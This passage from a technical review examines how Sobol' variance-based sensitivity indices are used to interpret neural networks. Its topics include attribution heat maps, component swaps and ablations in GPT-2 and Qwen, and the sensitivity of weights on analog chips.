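Fel and colleagues tested images only on convolutional networks, and their results may not carry over to other architectures. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks, seven of them transformers. Rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably hold on the transformers. They included RISE, occlusion and LIME (which fits a simple model to the outputs for randomly masked images), but not the Sobol' method. The Sobol' method's lead over RISE in 2021 is therefore weak evidence for choosing between the two on a current vision transformer.

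The choice of baseline can matter even more on transformers. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports deletion scores for networks that classify defects on silicon wafers. A small vision transformer had the best score, 0.221, when deleted pixels were set to zero, but one of the two worst, 0.693, when they were blurred. The explanations came from the transformer's attention weights, not Sobol' indices, but the same test would also apply to explanations based on Sobol' indices.

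*Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library for language models that offers the Sobol' method alongside occlusion, LIME and a Shapley-based method. The library can explain a classification or a chosen word of generated text, and analysts can mask tokens, words or whole sentences. With 32 rows, a 500-word prompt of 25 sentences would take 16,064 runs if the analyst masks single words, but only 864 if they mask sentences. The library makes the method easy to use, but the evidence for it on text still comes mainly from the film-review test, in which it did worse than removing one word at a time.

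### Does the heat map help anyone?

Fel applied seven attribution methods to a network that recognises French railway signals. On 100 test images, RISE, SmoothGrad (which averages derivatives over noisy copies of the image) and the Sobol' method did best on the deletion and insertion tests combined. For red, yellow and violet signals, the heat maps centred on the lamps. For white signals, which the network also classified correctly, the maps highlighted areas away from the lamps, and these areas varied between images. The maps did not show what the network was using to recognise white signals. Fel then generated images that maximise the network's score for "white", and these suggested that it might be using the frame around the light.

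The thesis also reports experiments with 1,150 people on whether attribution methods help users. Participants saw a network's predictions with heat maps, then predicted its answers on new images without heat maps. The experiments covered three situations: a husky-or-wolf classifier that relied on the background, a leaf classifier that is hard for non-experts to follow, and ImageNet images, half of which the network had misclassified. Heat maps were enough to expose a bias in simple cases but helped little in complex ones. SmoothGrad was the most useful method tested. Deletion is a faithfulness score, and no score of this kind predicted which methods would help.

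The Sobol' method has its best results on the deletion test, so those results are weak evidence that it would help a user. One of Fel's explanations for the failures is that a heat map shows which parts of an image affect a network's output, but not which features in those parts matter. In the lynx photograph, a hot patch over an eye could mean that the network responds to the eye's shape, its colour or the fur around it, and more runs would not show which.

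## Can they show what the parts inside a network do?

Researchers can overwrite any value inside a network in the middle of a run and record how the output changes. This lets them treat a part of the network as an input and estimate its Sobol' index. The difficulty is that the network computes each internal value from earlier ones, so these "inputs" are never independent.

### Swapping a component's contribution, or setting it to zero

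Most of this work concerns transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each token. Every layer updates these vectors. Its attention part moves information between tokens, and then its MLP part (a multilayer perceptron, or small standard network) processes each token's vector separately. Each part adds its result to the vector. Researchers call these results activations. They change from text to text, while the network's parameters stay the same after training.

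Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers and therefore 24 such components. Their output Y is the network's score for the correct next token minus its score for a chosen wrong one, before softmax. Their method, Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition, has five steps for each component:

1. Run the network on a prompt and record Y.
2. Pick a donor prompt from the ten most similar prompts, meaning those with a similar Y and similar amounts of influence from each layer.
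3. Run the first prompt again, but replace what the component adds to the last token's vector with what it added for the donor. The later layers then compute as usual. This gives Y_swap.
4. Run the first prompt once more with the component's contribution set to zero. This gives Y_zero.
5. Average the squared changes over many prompts and divide by 2 Var(Y):

swap index = E[(Y − Y_swap)²] / (2 Var(Y))

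zero index = E[(Y − Y_zero)²] / (2 Var(Y))

The result, δ, is the swap index minus the zero index. If δ is positive, wrong content does more damage than no content, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the component transports content specific to the prompt. If δ is negative, they conclude that later layers need the component's contribution but depend less on what it contains.

### What the method found in factual recall

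For one test prompt, "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", GPT-2 small ranks "Yahoo" first. When Guo and colleagues replaced the first MLP layer's contribution with the one from a prompt about where to find the Cologne Carnival, "Yahoo" fell to 95th place.

Over 500 matched pairs of factual prompts, the first MLP layer had the largest swap index of the 24 components, 0.181. The attention part of the tenth layer came second with 0.044. The zero index of the first MLP layer was 0.078, so its δ was 0.103. Three standard scores ranked the same layer much lower:

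| Score | Rank of the first MLP layer |
| --- | --- |
| Swap index | 1st |
| Zero ablation | 9th |
| Direct logit attribution (what a component adds directly to the answer's score) | 11th |
| AtP* (an estimate from derivatives) | 13th |

Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that deleting a component that transports content understates its importance. But judging by their figures, how the effect is summarised seems to matter more than which intervention is used. The lowest δ of any component was −0.007, and no component except the first MLP layer had a swap index above 0.044, so no other zero index can exceed 0.044 + 0.007 = 0.051. The first MLP layer therefore also comes first on the zero index. The ranking that put it 9th must summarise the same kind of run differently, probably by the average fall in Y, which Guo and colleagues use in another test. If zeroing a component raises Y by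 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average fall is 0, while the average squared change is 1.

That other test kept only a few components at the last token, zeroed the others at that token, and measured how often the network still ranked the correct answer above the wrong one. The full network ranked the correct answer higher for 91.2 per cent of the prompts.

| Components kept | Chosen by swap index | Chosen by average fall after zeroing | Chosen at random |
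| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 70.0% | 57.4% | 59.5% |
| 4 | 75.4% | 78.0% | 63.1% |
| 8 | 81.6% | 81.4% | 67.7% |

The swap index chose a clearly better pair of components, but its advantage in accuracy had disappeared by four components. Guo and colleagues also calculate how many parameters an engineer could delete on this basis, but the test doesn't support that calculation because the zeroed components were still active on all the earlier tokens.

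### Relation and subject

A factual prompt has a subject, such as Yahoo! Tech, and a relation, such as "is owned by". Guo and colleagues tested which of the two a component responds to by choosing donors that shared the subject, the relation or neither with the original prompt, with 141 pairs for each kind of donor. The swap index of the first MLP layer was 0.214 when the donor shared neither. It fell to 0.172 when the donor had the same subject and to 0.081 when it had the same relation, so the layer's contribution depends mostly on the relation.

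The attention part of the tenth layer showed the reverse. Its index fell from 0.067 to 0.014 when the donor had the same subject and hardly changed when the donor had the same relation. Each attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel. When Guo and colleagues repeated the swaps for single heads in the last three layers, the highest index, 0.041, was for a head in the tenth layer that earlier research had linked to retrieving facts.

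The result for late attention is more convincing than the one for the first MLP layer. Donors with the same subject matched the original prompt less closely than donors with the same relation, with a median gap in Y 1.63 times as large. Looser matching should raise the index, yet late attention had a lower index with same-subject donors. The first MLP layer had a higher index with those donors, so looser matching could explain part of the contrast, although Guo and colleagues describe the looser matching as making the relation effect conservative. The distortion is probably small, because completely random donors gave this layer about the same index as matched ones.

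The first MLP layer may also respond to something simpler than the relation. At the last token it receives only that token, often a word like "by" or "in", and whatever a single attention layer has added. Swapping its contribution may mostly change the information later layers receive about which word ended the prompt.

The index also varied widely between relations. It was 0.93 for prompts about ownership, such as the Yahoo! example, but above 0.10 for only 11 of the 22 relations with enough prompts.

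A changed vector can affect the answer directly, since each layer only adds to it, or by changing what later layers compute. To separate these, Guo and colleagues swapped the first MLP layer's contribution but held the late layers' contributions at their values from the unaltered run. Holding them fixed removed 82 per cent of the mean squared change in Y (95 per cent confidence interval 77 to 86), so most of the swap's effect passes through the late layers. Late MLP layers alone accounted for 57 points, late attention alone for 17, and the other 8 were shared.

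### Another model and two more tasks

The results for factual recall were less clear in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a larger model with 28 layers. Its first attention layer had the largest swap index but a strongly negative δ, so it isn't a content channel by the method's criterion. Its first MLP layer had a modest positive δ and a swap index 5.37 times its zero index, the highest ratio of any component in either model. Both models therefore have a first MLP layer with a positive δ, but their most important components differ.

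A component's role can also change from one task to another. In the second task, the prompt names two people, says that one of them gave something away, and stops before the recipient's name. The attention parts of GPT-2 small's tenth and eleventh layers had the largest δ, at 0.446 and 0.237, while the first MLP layer had −0.122. In the third task, the network had to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Late attention again had the largest δ among the components that Guo and colleagues considered valid to interpret, which excluded both parts of the first layer, whose indices were above 1. In one example, swapping the first MLP layer's contribution moved the correct word from 1st to 3,408th in the network's ranking of possible next words.

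### How far are these Sobol' indices?

The factor of 2 in the denominator comes from pick-freeze, which redraws an input independently. Setting a component to zero does not draw it from its distribution, so the derivation fails for the zero index.

To see what the zero index measures instead, suppose a component adds an amount A to Y, where A has mean m and variance v and is independent of everything else. The table gives the mean squared change in Y for three replacements, and that change divided by 2 Var(Y).

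| Replacement for A | Mean squared change | Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An independent draw | 2v | v / Var(Y) |
| Zero | v + m² | (v + m²) / (2 Var(Y)) |
| The mean, m | v | v / (2 Var(Y)) |

Only the first row is the total-order index. A component that adds 3 to every Y has a total-order index of 0, but its zero index is 9/(2 Var(Y)), which is above 1 if Var(Y) is below 4.5. The difference δ is (v − m²)/(2 Var(Y)), so it is positive only when the component's contribution varies by more than its average size. Guo and colleagues prove an approximate version of this formula for their method, calling v "content" and m² "substrate". These names are reasonable, but a positive δ doesn't by itself show that wrong content confuses the network.

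The last row also weakens one of their checks. When they replaced each component with its mean, the swap index was still larger, at 0.170 against 0.103 for the first MLP layer and 0.038 against 0.027 for late attention. In the simple case, the swap index is always twice the mean-replacement index, so it would be larger for any component that has an effect. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025) relies on the same fact to shrink networks. It ranks hidden units by the variance of their activations and replaces the least variable ones with their means.

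A stricter test of whether the swap index is a Sobol' index compares it with the zero index. If the inputs are independent, replacing one with a constant causes at least half the mean squared error of replacing it with a random redraw, so the swap index can be at most twice the zero index, whatever the model. For the first MLP layer, the swap index is 2.31 times the zero index in GPT-2 small, which may be within sampling error of 2, and 5.37 times in Qwen, which is hard to explain by sampling error. Swaps must sometimes create combinations of activations that don't occur in ordinary runs, and the later layers respond strongly to them.

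Replacing an activation can delete information the network needs, but it can also give the later layers false or inconsistent information. Li and Janson (2024) call this second effect "spoofing" in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. To reduce it, they search for the constant that does the least damage to the network's predictions. On the task with two names, using GPT-2 small, this constant did a small fraction of the damage done by the usual replacements.

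| Usual replacement | Damage from the best constant, as a share of the usual damage (median component) |
| --- | --- |
| Zero | 11.1% |
| The mean | 33.0% |
| The activation from a random prompt | 17.7% |

Li and Janson conclude that spoofing accounts for most of the damage that the usual methods measure. The limit of 2 doesn't apply to their figures, because they measure damage as a difference between probability distributions, not as squared error. The gap to random prompts still suggests the same conclusion.

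Conditional resampling is the usual way to avoid impossible combinations, but it doesn't help here. The earlier activations together determine a component's output, so redrawing that output conditional on all of them would never change it, and every total-order index would be exactly 0. Guo and colleagues describe their matched donors as an approximate conditional distribution, similar in spirit to the redraws in Sobol-CPI. But the matching made little difference. The first MLP layer's index stayed between 0.124 and 0.189 whether the donor was the single nearest prompt, one of the nearest 100 or any prompt. Using random noise instead of a donor's activation still gave 0.101, more than half of the published 0.181, so much of the index doesn't depend on the donor's content.

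### The error bound and the warning sign

Guo and colleagues compare their index with an ideal one, the total-order index that the component would have if every component's activation were drawn independently from its own distribution. They prove that

|matched index − ideal index| ≤ (16 B ε_int + 3 ε_dep) / v_0

B is the largest possible output size, and v_0 is a lower bound on the variance of Y in the ideal case. The error ε_int measures how far an actual swap is from a true redraw of the component. The error ε_dep measures how much the variance and the squared changes differ between real, dependent activations and independent ones. Matching donors can reduce ε_int but not ε_dep.

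The bound is too loose to certify a particular result. Suppose |Y| never exceeds 10 and v_0 is 4. Even with no error from dependence, ε_int would have to be about 0.001 for the bound to guarantee an index to within 0.05. Guo and colleagues checked the bound on a synthetic network with two components, where they could calculate both errors. It held in all 16 settings that met the theorem's conditions, usually by a comfortable margin. They report no such calculation for the language models.

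The ideal index lies between 0 and 1, so they also treat a swap or zero index above 1 as a warning sign and exclude the component. This happened for 3 of the 72 combinations of component and task in GPT-2 small, all in the first layer and none in factual recall. The warning catches only extreme failures. In a similar synthetic network, one component had an index of about 0.01 with closely matched donors and above 1 with random ones. With donors in between, the index could be 50 times too large without triggering the warning. The zero index can also be above 1 when nothing has gone wrong, as with the component that always adds 3.

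Squared measures also can't show the direction of an effect. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) keeps the sign by shifting an attention head's output two standard deviations each way along a direction that separates two instructions. The head's influence is the difference between the two responses at a later point in the network, divided by 4. The paper measures importance separately, as the drop in the correct answer's margin when the head's output is replaced with its mean.

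### What changes a single unit?

Treating the internal part as the output instead of an input avoids the dependence problem. Kharyuk and colleagues did this for AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18. They used independently drawn augmentation settings as the inputs and treated every recorded activation as a separate output.

The experiment used two sets of image changes. The first set was erasing a rectangle, sharpening, shifting, turning the image grey and blurring it. The second was changing the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, flipping the image horizontally, rotating it and blurring it inside a small ellipse. Three more inputs were the class of the photograph, whether it came from the training data, and the order of the changes. For AlexNet and ResNet18, the first set took 2.4 million runs and the second took 2.9 million. Each run gives every activation, so analysing hundreds of thousands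 of them as outputs needed no extra runs.

The first-order index of the photograph's class rose with depth, while changes to the image mattered less. We would expect this from a classifier, which has to ignore a blur or a shift to name the object. But some deep units stayed sensitive to simple changes, including one in AlexNet that responded to greyscale and saturation. The order in which the changes were applied had a low first-order index but a high total-order index, so it mattered mainly through interactions.

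A Sobol' index is a share of the unit's own variance, so a unit that barely varies can have a high index. Kharyuk and colleagues found no link between the units most sensitive to a single change and those that varied most. A high index therefore doesn't show that a unit matters to the network's answer.

To check the indices, they used each sensitivity map to alter the activations and recorded how the network's accuracy changed. If a map marks the units that respond to blurring, for example, altering those units should affect accuracy most on blurred images. First-order indices and Shapley values passed this test for several image changes, including blurring, greyscale, erasing and hue. Total-order indices mostly failed it, probably because they also include interactions with the other image changes.

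The results for individual classes are weaker. In AlexNet, the classes with the highest first-order indices for erasing a rectangle were screens, televisions and monitors, which are filled rectangles, but these indices were only 0.04 to 0.06. In VGG11, "cliff dwelling" ranked first for five of the seven changes in the second set, including contrast, the flip and the elliptical blur. Kharyuk and colleagues suggest reasons for several of these rankings, such as that landscapes look much the same when flipped, but one class ranking first for so many changes is poor evidence of specialised responses.

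### Which parameters are sensitive to error?

Analysts can also treat a network's parameters as the uncertain inputs. *Subinterval Sensitivity for High Dimensional Models* (Ochnio and de Angelis, 2025) does this for a tiny network with five ReLU units and 16 parameters, trained to approximate the curve t³ − 3t² + 2t + 5. They let each parameter vary by up to 1 on either side of its trained value and estimated total-order indices at 31 values of t between −2 and 4, using samples of 8,192.

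The first-layer weights had the highest indices. At t = 4, where the curve climbs steeply, the weight leading into the unit responsible for the climb had an index of 0.79. The output-layer weights had indices close to 0, with a maximum of 0.08. The difference partly reflects the chosen ranges, since a change of 1 is large for a first-layer weight of 1 and small for an output weight of 13. Varying each weight by, say, 10 per cent either side of its value could produce quite a different ranking.

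Ochnio and de Angelis then added a sixth unit that switches on only when t is above 9. Even with its weight and threshold at the most favourable ends of their ranges, its input at t = 4 only just reaches zero, so the unit can't affect the output. All three of its parameters had a total-order index of 0 at every t.

In most networks the parameters are known exactly, so Sobol' indices of the parameters measure how fragile the output is, not what each parameter does. Analog chips do have uncertain parameters, because they store each weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny device, and programming the device always leaves some error. More precise programming takes more energy, so engineers want to know which weights need it. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (Portone, Debusschere and colleagues, 2025) estimates first-order indices of these errors in two simulated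 chips.

Pick-freeze was impossible because the simulator doesn't let an analyst set individual conductances. It would also have been far too slow, since a network with 174,128 weights needs 174,130 runs for a single row. Portone and colleagues used ordinary random runs instead. For each weight, they sorted the runs into 50 bins by the weight's value, computed the output's variance within each bin, and averaged those variances. Dividing that average by the total variance gives the share the weight leaves unexplained, and subtracting this share from 1 gives an estimate of S_i. They processed the runs in batches because 10,000 runs of the larger network fill about 13 gigabytes of memory.

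With so many weights, small errors in the estimated indices add up. In a test function with 1,000 inputs, the exact first-order indices sum to 0.35, but the positive estimates from 1,000 runs summed to 4.37. Estimates for inputs with no effect fall on both sides of zero, so the negative ones show how large the noise is. Portone and colleagues therefore kept only the indices above four times the spread of the negative estimates. With 100,000 runs, the indices they kept summed to 0.29.

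| | Satellite image network | Photograph classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | 10,696 | 174,128 |
| Output | Average predicted brightness of a spot | Share of 1,000 photographs classified correctly |
| Runs | 50,000 | 750,000 |
| Weights kept | 209 | 1,205 |
| Sum of their first-order indices | 0.96 | 0.28 |

In the satellite network, the ten largest indices added up to 0.52, and eight of them belonged to the first layer. In the classifier, 768 of the 1,205 weights were in the second layer, and these accounted for 0.24 of the 0.28. The programming errors lowered the classifier's average accuracy from 88.9 per cent to about 68 per cent, so the choice of which weights to protect matters in practice.

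The list for the classifier is much less complete than the one for the satellite network. The other 72 per cent of the variance comes from interactions and from weights too weak to stand out from the noise, and first-order indices can't separate these two sources. A weight that matters mainly through interactions could be missing from the list. Portone and colleagues expect that programming the selected weights more precisely will make the output vary less, but they have not yet measured by how much.
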